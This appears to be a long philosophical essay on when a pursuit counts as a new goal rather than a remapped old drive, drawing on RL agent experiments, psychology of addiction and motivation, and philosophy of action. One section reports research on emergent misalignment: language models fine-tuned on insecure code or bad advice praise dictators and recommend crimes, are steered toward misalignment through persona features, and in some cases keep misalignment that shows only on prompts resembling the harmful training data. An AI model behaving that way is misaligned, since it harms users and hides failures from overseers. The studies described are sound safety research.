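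| Persistence after satisfaction | Make the input or activity match a state in which the old pursuit is complete | The new pursuit continues until its own object loses value |
| A value of its own | Find what makes the network favour the new target and separate it from the earlier disposition | It still works |

### Transplanting a pursuit

*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* reports an attempt to find the parameters behind particular goals. The agent, a network with about 5 million parameters, played Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft where the player has to survive, fight monsters, gather materials and make tools. After a billion steps of ordinary training, the researcher trained twelve versions of the agent for another 50 million steps each, rewarding each version for only one thing: killing one kind of creature (cows, snails, zombies or skeletons), making one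 item (torches or arrows), gathering one material (coal, iron, stone or wood), or placing stone on either water or lava.

The researcher then ranked each copy's parameters by how much they had changed and transplanted only the most changed ones into the original agent. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 parameters, or 0.01 to 1 per cent of the total, was enough for the original agent to earn as much as the retrained copy.

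When the researcher repeated the training five times for the same reward, many of the same parameters changed most, whereas chance would have produced almost no overlap. The parameters that changed most for hunting zombies overlapped heavily with those for hunting skeletons. When the researcher transplanted two sets of parameters at once, the agent mostly pursued both targets.

This may be weaker evidence for separable goals than it looks, because the transplant may have strengthened tendencies the agent already had. The researcher had penalised changes to the parameters during the extra training, which favours small changes, and a small change could greatly strengthen an existing tendency without being the source of it. The original agent also had some use for everything on the list. Ordinary training had rewarded ten of the twelve activities the first time the agent completed them in an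 episode, and placing stone on water or lava helped it to get around.

The researcher considers whether the parameters evaluate actions by how well they serve a goal or strengthen reflexes, such as a tendency to approach coal when it is visible. Other results favour reflexes. The researcher trained simple classifiers to predict the agent's next achievement from its internal activity, but classifiers that used only information from the game did about as well. Pushing the activity in the directions that the first classifiers had found did not redirect the agent.

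A stricter experiment would first remove the original agent's tendency to hunt cows, then transplant the cow-hunting parameters. If the agent then hunted cows, the transplant would have done more than strengthen an old tendency.

The key-collecting agent shows that a network can pursue distinct targets without storing them separately. The same parts of its network respond to all the keys and the gem, at different levels. In a maze without locks, the agent went to the blue key first 93 per cent of the time. When the researchers added the same constant to all the activity in one layer, it went to the green key first 94 per cent of the time. So we can call a pursuit a goal without finding a separate set of parameters for it, and the Craftax result suggests that finding one isn't enough to call it a goal.

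### Preferences that survive retraining

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied how an agent's whole training history affects what it pursues. They trained agents in small mazes to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents had one target throughout, while others switched to a second target after 3 million steps and trained for 3 million more. Brown and Young then put each of 298 agents in mazes containing two objects, using all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first.

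The agents' preferences were fairly consistent, although training did not require this. Scores fitted to three quarters of an agent's choices predicted which object it favoured in about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

Early preferences also lasted. An agent that learned to reach blue diamonds and then red crosses still strongly favoured blue objects and diamonds. But when both targets were red, the second round of training mostly strengthened the agent's preference for red, and it favoured crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses did. The researchers could train matching agents with different first targets, so they could properly test how an agent's training history affects its later preferences.

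To explain the pattern, Brown and Young propose a method they call latent policy gradients. It summarises an agent with ten numbers, or latent variables, in place of its 4.8 million parameters. There is one for each of the four colours and six shapes. The value of an object to the agent is

V = φ · Sw

Here φ lists the object's features, w contains the ten latent variables, and S is a table of how strongly each feature affects learning and how much training on one feature carries over to others. In the simplest case, simulated training changes w until the value of the current target reaches a fixed level.

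Suppose this level is 2, every variable starts at 0, all features are equally noticeable and nothing spills over. An agent trained on red rings ends up with 1 for red and 1 for ring. If its target then changes to red crosses, a red cross is already worth 1 because it is red. Training has to add only 1 more, half to red and half to cross.

| Training | Red | Cross | Ring | Blue | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
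| Red cross only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red ring, then red cross | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The model, with 57 adjustable numbers shared by all the agents, correctly predicted the preferred object in 88 per cent of clear cases. A version that considered only the last stage of training was correct in 77 per cent, but a version that ignored the order of the stages was correct in 87 per cent. The model therefore explains lasting preferences better than it explains the effects of order.

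In the model's terms, S works like a representation and w like a set of values, so training changes what the agent values, which suggests a new goal. But only the product Sw affects the agent's choices. Unless w was zero before the second stage, a remapping could produce the same choices, because we could keep the earlier w and change S to give each object exactly the value it has after training, as in the formal argument.

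The shared table makes that recipe less attractive. Brown and Young used a single table, S, for all 298 agents. When they fitted the model only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted two-stage agents with an error of 0.185, compared with 0.264 for the version without memory and 0.378 for guessing. Someone who wants to hold w fixed needs a different S for each training history, and has to explain why one table works so well.

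But the latent variables are inferred from the agents' choices, so they can't show what changed inside the networks. Each network has early layers that process the image and a final layer that selects a move. A researcher could swap the final layers of two copies of an agent, one saved before the second stage and one after. If the later copy kept its new preference for crosses and the earlier copy didn't gain it, training would have changed how the agent's early layers represent objects.

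The model does predict how much a new goal depends on old preferences. In the example, if the agent started with red rings, a red cross gets three quarters of its value from being red, so the agent is largely following an old preference. If the agent started with blue diamonds, a red cross would keep all its value even if the preferences for blue and for diamonds vanished, so it would pass the removal test. Someone who thinks the agent is still following an old drive could say that it has a general drive to reach objects, but most agents ignored most objects, so they would have to explain why the drive is selective.

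Brown and Young trained only one agent for each training history, using one type of network in one type of maze. They never removed a preference from an agent, so the claim about blue diamonds is still a prediction.

### When the caregiver leaves

An earlier experiment resembles the pianist's childhood more closely. In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) trained an agent to reach a green square on a small grid. Each step forward carried a small penalty, and a simulated caregiver gave the agent a large reward for reaching the square. The caregiver left after 6,000 episodes.

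An ordinary agent that kept learning soon stopped going to the square. This is what we would expect of a cached value when nothing supports it any longer. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner then gave another agent a second network, which learned to predict the caregiver's rewards. When the caregiver was absent, the agent received the predicted reward in place of the real one. Its total reward was

U = Rₑ + P·Rₛ + (1 − P)·Rᵢ

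where Rₑ is the reward or cost from the surroundings, Rₛ is the caregiver's reward, Rᵢ is the internal one, and P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 otherwise. This agent went on reaching the square as often as an agent whose caregiver had stayed. Agents that had trained on grids with one obstacle could also use the internal reward to learn grids with five.

The internal reward is independent of the caregiver's by the removal test, because the caregiver's term is now multiplied by zero. But a defender of remapping could compare the internal reward to the father's imagined "lovely" and say that the agent still seeks approval, though it now accepts an imitation.

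When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner gave the second network only a twelfth of the usual training data, the agent earned more and more internal reward after the caregiver left but reached the square less often. It had learned to move in loops that the second network wrongly scored as successes. The agent was pursuing something the caregiver had never rewarded, so the internal reward had content of its own, although one could still call it an inaccurate memory of the caregiver's approval.

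The model shows that a learned reward can sustain behaviour after the original reward has gone, but not that networks develop such rewards by themselves, because the programmers built in the second network and the rule for switching to it. They also stopped correcting the second network when the caregiver left. If it had kept learning from the caregiver's silence, the internal reward would presumably have faded too.

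### Bad advice and the toxic persona

Language models, the networks behind chatbots, first learn to predict text from huge collections of writing. Developers then train them to act as helpful assistants. Anyone who wants a model for a special purpose can fine-tune it, which means training it further, usually briefly.

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. The models then praised dictators and recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code, which Betley's group called emergent misalignment. Most of the effect disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that 20 per cent of answers were misaligned on eight selected questions, but only 6 per cent were on a set of 48 fixed in advance.

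The fine-tuning might have created a new disposition or strengthened one the model already had. To investigate this, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down a network's activity into simpler patterns called features (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", became more active in the misaligned models. In the original text-predicting model, it had responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters.

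Increasing this feature's activity made a normal model misaligned, and decreasing it made a misaligned model behave better. OpenAI also reports that some misaligned models described themselves in their written reasoning as having a "bad boy persona". A few hundred harmless training examples were enough to restore good behaviour. These results suggest remapping, in which an old persona appears in new situations.

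But the autoencoder had learned its features from the model before fine-tuning, so it could describe the fine-tuned model only in terms of patterns the original model already had. This made it much more likely to find an old feature than a new one. The steering results are better evidence because they show that activity in an old feature can produce the behaviour.

In OpenAI's more recent *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, researchers restored good behaviour by strengthening features that had weakened during fine-tuning. Weakening many of the features that worked best for this did little to make a normal model misaligned. Fine-tuning may therefore work partly by removing a restraint, as well as by strengthening a villainous persona.

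Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated this kind of analysis on four openly available models. After fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, the models gave misaligned answers to between 17 and 35 per cent of the test questions. Features for sarcasm, manipulation and evading restrictions became more active, and features for refusal and the assistant's identity became less active. Steering a single feature in a normal model produced misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time, a higher rate than fine-tuning produced. Steering random features almost never had this effect.

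However, how strongly a feature could cause misalignment didn't predict how well it could correct it. In two of the models, the features that most readily made the normal version misaligned didn't correct all the fine-tuned versions. So a feature that can produce a behaviour isn't necessarily what causes it in a particular model.

Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web pages for text that activated these features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those pages did not reliably make the models misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. If fine-tuning only had to reactivate an existing persona, the original stories might have been enough. Evidently the form of the training text, or something about machine-written phrasing, also matters.

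### Blocking the persona during and after training

Nadaf came closest to running the removal test. He looked for the persona in a 14-billion-parameter model before any harmful fine-tuning. He had the model process the same text twice, once after a description of the speaker as reckless and once after a description of the speaker as careful. The difference in activity reflected the model's representation of the speaker, and it was similar across four unrelated subjects, including medicine and code.

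He then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while blocking this pattern of activity. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero, whereas blocking a random pattern of the same size left it at 27.5 per cent. Adding the persona pattern to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time.

Blocking the pattern throughout training corresponds to the history test. For the removal test, Nadaf blocked it in an already misaligned model, which removed only 36 per cent of the misalignment.

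| When Nadaf blocked the persona | Counterpart for the pianist | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Throughout fine-tuning | She never had the wish for approval | No misaligned answers |
| After fine-tuning | She loses the wish now | About a third of the misalignment disappears |

The remaining two thirds could mean that the disposition no longer needs the persona that gave rise to it, which would support the view that the network acquired a new goal. Nadaf points out that blocking the pattern afterwards may instead be a weaker intervention. Another old disposition might also have taken over.

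The first result also has a problem. A model that couldn't use the persona during training failed to learn to give the bad advice itself, and its score on that task fell from 0.902 to zero. Nadaf can't rule out that he removed the model's ability to represent any bad character. Giving reckless advice may require that ability, much as playing the piano requires dopamine.

His findings also come from a single model already trained as an assistant, so the persona might come from that training and not from the original text. When he fine-tuned this model on insecure code, it gave misaligned answers in 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of cases, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 per cent when the code was presented as educational. Betley's group found the reverse. He also cites work by Schreiber and Goldstein in which emergent misalignment mostly did not appear in openly available models, although Vetter and colleagues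 produced it in all four of theirs.

### Other explanations of emergent misalignment

Nadaf favours the view that a model treats bad advice as evidence about who is speaking, and then answers every question as that kind of speaker would. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) summarises a rival argument by Soligo and colleagues that misalignment spreads in training because behaving badly in general is easier to learn than behaving badly on one task. The two views may be compatible, because if a model can already imitate a villain, training needs to change it only slightly to make it answer as one.

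*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning can also damage a model's ability to keep different characters apart. Some of the bad behaviour would then come from this damage rather than from a stronger villainous character. But Aneja, Mittal and colleagues, in *Intrinsic Guardrails*, found that the arrangement of personality traits inside models stays highly stable after harmful fine-tuning. Both could be right, since the relations between traits might survive while a model gets worse at acting out individual characters.

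There may also be more than one harmful persona. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) reports on a model fine-tuned on six sets of harmful data. The resulting models described themselves differently depending on the data, and they fell into two distinct types. A single old persona can't explain this unless training also changes how that persona is expressed. Many old personas could explain it, but unless we know which ones a model has before fine-tuning, that explanation would fit any result.

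The quick recovery after harmless training could also mean two things. The training may have removed the bad disposition, or it may have left the disposition in place but reduced the range of situations that trigger it. *Knowingly Wrong* describes work by Dubiński and colleagues in which general tests no longer detected the misalignment after such training, but it remained intact on prompts that resembled the original harmful data. That is a remapping, and a researcher who ran only general tests would mistake it for the loss of a goal.

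### Is a persona a drive?

Even if the villain character was in the model before fine-tuning, it may not have been a drive. Nadaf's original model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. It could represent a reckless speaker, but it had no standing tendency to act as one. Similarly, an actor can play Iago convincingly without wanting to ruin his friends. If he began to betray them after a long run in the part, we could trace the change to a character he already knew how to play, but his wish to betray them would be new.

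A feature that exists before training shows that the representation is old, but the motivation may still be new. Fine-tuning counts as remapping only if the persona already influenced the model's behavior in some situations. There is some evidence that it did, because the toxic persona feature is also active when users try to talk a model out of its role as an assistant. A model that behaves badly then has at least a conditional disposition to do so.

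It is also unclear whether the fine-tuned models have acquired a goal. In most of this work, another language model graded their answers to questions, and a model that praises a dictator in an answer hasn't adjusted its behaviour to bring anything about. To test for a goal, researchers could give a misaligned model a task in which it can cause a particular harm, then block the obvious way to cause it. A model with the goal of causing that harm should look for another way, while a model that only gives villainous answers should carry on with the task.

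## Which cases do the tests leave undecided?

The tests give unclear or conflicting answers about vague ends that people make specific, desires that people reach by reasoning, and addictions. In each case the pursuit grew out of an older motive, and it is hard to say whether it still depends on that motive.

### When a vague end becomes specific

Suppose a law student wants a good life but has no clear idea of what that would be for him. Over a few years he comes to want a life in music, so he leaves law school, practises the cello five hours a day and auditions for orchestras. He may have acquired a new goal, or he may still have his old goal of a good life and now know what that life would be.

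Aristotle held that we deliberate about what contributes to our ends, not about the ends themselves. A doctor considers how to heal a patient, not whether to. Aurel Kolnai rejected this view in his 1962 paper "Deliberation is of Ends". Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, found two different relations in Aristotle's talk of what is "toward the end". Some things cause the end, as when a cloak covers a cold man's body or a drug relieves pain. Others count in themselves as achieving the end, wholly or in part. Playing in a quartet, for example, is part of a student's good life rather than a cause of it.

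Richardson (1994), in *Specifying ends*, called the step from the vague end to the definite one "specification", and distinguished it from applying a rule and from choosing a means. Roughly, one end specifies another if anything that achieves the first also achieves the second, and the details the first adds are relevant to the second. For example, "a good life spent making music" specifies "a good life", but "a good life in odd socks" doesn't, because the socks are irrelevant to whether the life is good.

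An end may be too vague to act on until someone specifies it. Millgram (2008), in *Specificationism*, gives the example of Aramis, a transport system on which French government bodies and their main contractor spent about half a billion francs in the 1970s and 1980s. A passenger would enter a destination and arrive there without changing trains. Commuters might well have told the engineers to build it, but nobody could order a part until the engineers had decided exactly what they were building.

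Having a goal requires adjusting one's behaviour towards it, and the student could hardly do that for a good life while he had no idea what would count as one. So the life in music may be his first real goal in this area, which would make it new in one sense. But his motivation for it may still come entirely from his wish for a good life, in which case it isn't goal acquisition. A "new goal" can mean a new target or a new source of motivation, and the student may have only a new target.

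The belief test helps somewhat. Suppose he meets the cellists he admires and finds them poor, injured and bitter. If he decides that a musician's life would be bad for him and goes back to law, the old wish was sustaining the new pursuit. If he wants the music even if it means giving up a good life, the old wish was not sustaining it.

The other tests are harder to apply. To remove the old drive, we would have to remove his wish for his life to go well, and a man without that wish might give up nearly everything, not just music. We can't satisfy the wish temporarily, as we can with hunger. Nor can we supply a good life from another source, as a warm day supplies the warmth a cloak would, and see whether he loses interest in music. A happy marriage doesn't make music unnecessary to someone who now counts it as part of a good life.

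The answer depends largely on whether the student discovered what he wanted or decided it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* points out that people want to succeed in their careers or be loyal to their friends without being clear about what this requires, and it connects working this out with self-understanding. If the student's reflection only revealed what would have satisfied him all along, he still has his old want and can now describe it better.

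But perhaps medicine would have satisfied him equally well. *Vague Value* mentions a duty of beneficence, which would require people to help others in some way without requiring any particular act. A wish for a good life may likewise leave both music and medicine open, in which case his preference for music must come from something else. It might come from other old wants, for instance if most of his friends play, since *Rational Deliberation of Ends* observes that a person's other ends affect how best to specify any one of them. If no old want favours music, and he would now turn down a place at medical school that he would once have accepted, then his preference for music may count as something new, even though his wish for a good life is old.

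This assumes that someone can want a vague thing for its own sake. The philosopher Andrew Bacon argued that it isn't rational to care about vague matters for their own sake. Spencer (2022), in *Intrinsically Desiring the Vague*, disagrees, and holds that truth, for example, may be worth caring about for its own sake even where it is vague. If Bacon is right, a rational student must ultimately have cared about more precise things from the start, so specification looks like discovering what he already cared about. On Spencer's view, the student could have had an ultimate desire that left the details open.

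### Desires that people reason their way to

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel distinguished desires that "simply assail us", such as hunger, from desires we arrive at by decision and deliberation. He called the first kind unmotivated and the second motivated. If a hungry man finds the fridge empty and decides to go shopping, his desire to shop is motivated.

Nagel accepted that every intentional act involves a desire, but he thought this was trivially true. If a man saves for his old age, we can say that he wants to save, whatever led him to do it. He may have seen that he would need money at seventy and taken that as a reason to save. His desire would then come from his reasoning rather than prompt it. This is a version of the redescription problem, since a desire that we ascribe to someone merely because he acted can't explain why he acted.

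Nagel also held that certain general desires embody our acceptance of the principles of practical reason. The thesis chapter *Nagel's Internalism* points out that this could mean the desires express our acceptance or that they motivate it. On the second reading, Nagel would concede the argument to the followers of David Hume, who think that reasoning serves desires and can't produce one on its own.

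In 1990 R. Jay Wallace named the Humean rule the "desire-out, desire-in" principle. In *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, Sinhababu (2009) defends a version in which reasoning can change a person's desires only if the premises include a desire. He presents this as a fact about human beings and allows that other kinds of agent might work differently.

Sinhababu tests the principle on a case from the philosopher Stephen Darwall. Roberta grows up comfortably in a small town, vaguely aware that people suffer elsewhere. At university she sees a film about textile workers in the American South, who have lung disease, low wages and employers who break the law to keep unions out. Shocked and dismayed, she decides to spend a few hours a week handing out leaflets for a boycott. Darwall says a vivid awareness of the workers' situation can explain her decision without an earlier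 desire to relieve suffering.

Sinhababu replies that Roberta's shock is evidence of an earlier desire. People are displeased to learn that something they are averse to is more common than they thought. If Roberta had merely wanted to engage in relieving suffering, the film should have pleased her by offering an opportunity to do so. He adds an imaginary viewer, Pinkerton, who dislikes working-class people and enjoys seeing them beaten. Pinkerton understands the film as well as Roberta does, but responds by looking for a summer job with the employers' thugs. So a vivid awareness of suffering can't be enough to motivate someone to relieve it.

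Darwall asks why Roberta never looked for ways to reduce suffering before, if she was already averse to it. Sinhababu compares her to himself. He strongly desires that his mother not come to harm, but he goes for days without thinking about it because she is healthy and lives somewhere safe.

Roberta's supposed hidden aversion to other people's pain has consequences outside the film, so positing it is more than an empty redescription. If she already had the aversion at twelve, we would expect her to have been upset when a classmate broke an arm. If no one's pain had ever bothered her, we would have little reason to say that the film awakened an aversion rather than created one.

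Sinhababu also appeals to simplicity. Both sides accept that hunger, thirst and lust motivate people as desires. A theory that explains Roberta's decision the same way requires only one kind of motivation, while Darwall's theory requires two. This is a reason to look for an old desire behind her decision, but it is weak evidence about what she in particular wanted at eighteen.

Even if Sinhababu is right about Roberta and everyone else, his principle is about how reasoning produces a desire, and it leaves open what sustains the desire later. Suppose Roberta is fifty and has done union work for thirty years. She has seen so much suffering that it no longer troubles her, yet she still wants the union to win and gives up her Saturdays for it. Her desire has lasted longer than the aversion to suffering that produced it. That may be poor reasoning, but people often keep a belief long after they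 have forgotten the evidence for it, and they may keep desires in the same way. A different Roberta might still be averse to suffering and lose interest in the union as soon as the workers were safe and well paid. Both women satisfy Sinhababu's principle, but only the second is still acting on her original aversion to suffering.

The principle also applies only to reasoning. If years of meetings, songs and friendships made the union rewarding to her in itself, she could have acquired a new goal without violating the principle.

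### Working towards a value one doesn't yet hold

Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) describes people who try to acquire a value on purpose. A woman who finds classical music boring takes a music appreciation course because she hopes to come to love it. Callard calls her an aspirant, because she is trying to grasp a value that she so far understands only dimly. If she only wanted an easy credit or something to say at parties, she would already value what the course could give her, and Callard would call her ambitious instead.

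In the meantime, she needs a reason to sit through the symphonies. In Callard's account, she acts on a "proleptic" reason, which has one side that appeals to her now and another that she will appreciate only if she succeeds. For example, she may want to be like a teacher she admires, while knowing that this is an inadequate reason to listen to Brahms.

Callard also considers an objection to the idea that people can create their own values. If a new value follows from my existing values, it isn't really new, and if it doesn't follow from them, I didn't create it and it merely happened to me. She answers that we should explain a person's earlier efforts by the value they aim at, instead of deriving the value from what came before. A beginner's broken French makes sense as an attempt at French, even though the beginner can't yet speak it.

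A Humean could say that the woman had an ordinary desire all along, to become a music lover, and took the course to satisfy it. This may be true, and it would make her a good subject for the satiation test. Suppose that after three years the music absorbs her. She now has what she wanted, so if that desire alone sustained her listening, she should stop. If she carries on, something else must sustain it, though it could be an old wish to keep resembling her teacher.

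If she found out in the first month that the teacher was a fraud, she would probably drop the course. After three years, she might be sorry about him and go to the concert anyway. In between, there may be a period when losing her admiration for him would halve her interest in the music. Her listening could therefore count as an old drive in the first month and a new goal after three years, with no particular day on which it changed.

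### Goals inferred from past behaviour

People may also acquire goals by misreading themselves. In *Do humans derive values from fictitious imputed coherence?*, the AI researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt, suggests that people look back at their behaviour, ask what a coherent agent who behaved that way would have been pursuing, and adopt the answer as a goal. The goal is fictitious in that it need not have guided the earlier behaviour. At sixteen, the pianist might notice that she has practised nearly every day for nine years, conclude that music must matter to her, and treat it as if it does from then on.

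His examples include money and power. People have obvious reasons to want them as means, but someone who sees himself pursuing money year after year may decide that money itself is his goal. This may explain how means can turn into ends, as Allport claimed.

Some experimental evidence supports the general idea. In 1966 Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked Californian householders to put a large, ugly sign about careful driving on their front lawns. About 17 per cent of those with no earlier request agreed, compared with 76 per cent of those whom another researcher had earlier asked to display a small sign about safe driving. On Benson-Tilsen's hypothesis, the second group had inferred from the small sign that road safety was important to them.

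But about 48 per cent also agreed when they had earlier been asked to sign a petition to keep California beautiful. They could hardly have inferred from that request that they cared about road safety. They may have concluded that they were public-spirited, or that they were the kind of people who say yes to strangers. Benson-Tilsen notes that the data are mixed, since a good deed sometimes makes people feel free to act against the same cause afterwards.

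The petition illustrates a difficulty he raises himself. Any behaviour fits many possible aims, and he gives no rule for which one a person will pick. He suggests, for instance, that babies pay special attention to snakes and that people later interpret this attention to mean that snakes are dangerous. He then asks why they wouldn't instead conclude that snakes are good to eat, and whether there is anything the hypothesis couldn't explain.

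He does predict that someone who has adopted a value should go on acting on it when nobody is watching, whereas someone who only pretends to hold it, to impress others, has less reason to. The pianist's use of headphones is therefore evidence against pretence. In other cases, he thinks two descriptions may both be true. For example, we can say that a soap bubble tends towards the smallest surface, or that it obeys the laws of gas pressure and surface tension, and we can't decide between these descriptions by experiment.

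If the hypothesis is right about the pianist, she practised to win approval, took her practising as evidence that she loved music, and so came to love it. This process doesn't require her to keep wanting approval. But her love of music might depend on another old drive, such as a wish to be consistent or to make sense of her life.

Her love of music might also depend on her inference that she has always loved it. Suppose she finds her childhood diary and reads that she hated every lesson and practised only because she was afraid of disappointing her parents. If she loves music only because she believes she always has, the diary should weaken that love. If she goes on playing as usual, the goal no longer depends on the belief that produced it.

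### Wanting without liking

In 1993 Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson proposed the incentive-sensitisation theory of addiction. (Berridge later worked on the salt-lever experiment with a different Robinson.) They distinguished "wanting", the pull of a reward and its signals, from "liking", the pleasure of getting it. Repeated drug use makes the brain's dopamine systems more reactive in some people, and the change can last for years. Drugs and the things associated with them then attract these people more and more, although the drugs give no more pleasure than before and may give less.

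Cindy Wyvell and Berridge separated wanting from liking in rats in 2000. They injected amphetamine into the nucleus accumbens, which raised dopamine activity there. A cue for sugar then made the rats work much harder for sugar than usual, but their facial reactions to its taste showed no extra pleasure. Andrew Evans and colleagues found something similar in 2006 when they scanned patients with Parkinson's disease, some of whom took their dopamine medication compulsively. A dose released more dopamine in the compulsive patients, and the amount released correlated with how much patients wanted the drug, not how much they liked it.

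In a 2025 review, *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Terry Robinson and Berridge defend their theory's two main claims, that dopamine systems produce wanting rather than liking and that drugs can sensitise those systems in vulnerable people. The human evidence is mixed. Several scans of people who had recently given up cocaine found a weaker dopamine response to a stimulant, which looks like the opposite of sensitisation. Defenders reply that sensitised responses appear mainly around things a person associates with the drug, which are missing from a hospital scanner. Researchers can test this explanation by adding such cues.

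If the theory is correct, we still have to decide whether addiction is an old drive that a drug has redirected and, if so, which drive. The drive can't simply be the desire for pleasure, because the wanting grows even when the pleasure doesn't. Avoiding pain is a better candidate, since withdrawal hurts and another dose relieves the pain. This would be a remapping, and it probably explains part of what addicted people do. But it doesn't explain why people also relapse years after their withdrawal symptoms end.

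That leaves the dopamine system, which also makes food, sex and company attractive. But it seems to do more to make wanting possible than to determine what is wanted. So addiction may capture the old reward system, but only in the sense that a desire for heroin depends on the same machinery as other desires.

There is good evidence for the alternative, that addiction is a new goal. When their dealer goes to prison, addicted people find another. They borrow money, invent excuses and learn which pharmacies are careless, so their behaviour isn't just habit. But the satiation test also requires that a pursuit weaken when its object loses value, and many addicted people keep seeking the drug even though they say it no longer gives them pleasure and they would be better off without it.

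Philosophers disagree about whether to call this a desire. Shaw (2021, *Desire and What It's Rational to Do*) reports that Alex Gregory takes desiring something to be believing that one has a reason to pursue it. Gregory therefore says that an addict who sees no reason to take heroin has a "primitive compulsion or drive" to take it, and no desire for it. Shaw suspects special pleading and describes Tom, a chocolate lover looking at a dry sponge cake coated in chocolate. A scientist alters Tom so that chocolate will hurt him and give him no pleasure. Tom believes the scientist and now thinks the coating counts against eating the cake, but he still feels inclined to eat it. This seems to be an ordinary desire that his judgement has failed to remove, and Tom is not an addict. Shaw also counts desires for money and drugs among the basic desires that people can develop during their lives, meaning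 desires for things for their own sake that arise without deliberation.

The requirement about lost value assumed that being drawn to an outcome, enjoying it and judging it worthwhile rise and fall together, as they usually do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that someone who desires tea tends to make tea, to feel an urge for it if she doesn't get it, and to think about it in certain ways. But someone with an addiction can still be drawn to a drug she no longer enjoys or thinks worthwhile. If value means pleasure or approval, the drug has lost its value and she keeps pursuing it anyway, as she would out of habit, but if value means attraction, the drug hasn't lost any value.

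### How the cases compare

The table applies the tests to five pursuits. The entries for the pianist and the student are predictions, since nobody can run the experiments on them.

| Pursuit | Without the old drive | After the old drive is satisfied | A value of its own? | Do the tests agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rat's habit of pressing a lever | Continues for a time, which looks new | Continues, but ignores its own result, so it isn't a goal | No | No |
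| Money | Survives the loss of any one drive, perhaps not of all | Continues, possibly to provide for later needs | Little for most people, perhaps some for a miser | No |
| Addiction | Continues without hunger or withdrawal, which looks new | Continues and motivates learning, but can outlast pleasure | Apparently | Only if "value" means attraction |
| Solo piano playing | Probably continues without the wish for approval, but might stop without the wish for mastery | The same | Yes, unless the wish for mastery supplies it | Yes about approval, undecided about mastery |
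| A life in music as a form of the good life | Probably stops, along with much else | No clear way to satisfy the drive | He values it both for itself and as part of a good life | The tests barely apply |

The tests leave these pursuits undecided for different reasons. With the lever and the drug, the tests measure things that usually occur together but don't in these cases. With money and the piano, several old drives may be involved, and we can't rule them all out. The student's old drive is so broad that we can't remove or satisfy it without changing nearly everything else about him.

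### What the disagreement could mean

A sceptic can treat these results as proof that the distinction is meaningless. The pianist's playing is new relative to the drive for approval but may be old relative to the drive for mastery, so we can't classify it until we choose which drive to compare it with. And when the tests conflict, we have no further way to decide which one to believe. In 2011 the philosopher David Chalmers described a way to check whether a dispute is merely verbal by forbidding the disputed words and seeing whether any disagreement remains. Two psychologists might accept every entry in the table, yet one calls the desire for money an old drive and the other calls it a new goal. If they couldn't use those two phrases, they would have nothing left to disagree about.

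This is a strong argument against any fact about newness beyond what the tests measure, but a much weaker one against the tests themselves. Before seeing the results, the psychologists could state their disagreement without the forbidden phrases, because one would expect a miser who had lost every interest that money once served to keep counting withdrawn banknotes, and the other would expect him to stop. Disagreement over a term also doesn't show that it refers to nothing. In *Nature, agency, and the nature of agency*, Walden (2018) examines sceptical arguments about whether agency has a nature and concludes that agency, like art, is an essentially contested kind. People have argued for a century about whether Marcel Duchamp's urinal is art, and they haven't concluded from this that there is no such thing as art.

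A more moderate view is that the distinction is sound but vague. Some men are clearly bald and others clearly aren't, even though no exact number of hairs separates them, and motives can differ by degrees too. In the numerical example, the pianist valued playing alone at 9, of which 1 came from approval and 8 from the music. If those figures were reversed, we would say that she mostly wanted approval. If each were 4.5, there may be no answer. The woman in the music course passes through such a middle stage, and an agent in Brown and Young's model might too, if its target gets part of its value from an old preference for red. This vagueness does no harm as long as we can report the proportions.

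The vague reading fits the habit less well. A habit clearly survives the loss of its old reward and clearly has no outcome that it aims at, so it isn't halfway between an old drive and a new goal. In a 1964 book, William Alston distinguished two ways a word can be vague. "Bald" is vague because hair comes in degrees, while "religion" is vague because it is unclear how many of the typical features of religions, such as gods, rituals and a moral code, a movement needs. Habit and addiction would be borderline in the second way.

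The salt lever is a clear case of an old drive with a new object, but no experiment described so far has produced an equally clear new goal, one that passed all the tests. That may only be because so few pursuits have been fully tested. Still, a defender of the vague reading needs clear cases on both sides, and for now can only imagine a clear case of a new goal.

The remaining possibility is that "new goal" combines several distinctions, as "jade" once did. In 1863 the chemist Alexis Damour showed that carvers had been using that name for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Whether "real jade" contains sodium has no good answer until we say which mineral we mean. Similarly, we can ask separately whether a pursuit has a new target, whether it would survive without the old drive, whether it responds to the value of its own object, and whether achieving it can reward new learning. Different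 answers to these questions don't conflict. The law student's pursuit has a new target but perhaps meets none of the other conditions. The old lever press continues without hunger but doesn't respond to the value of its result.

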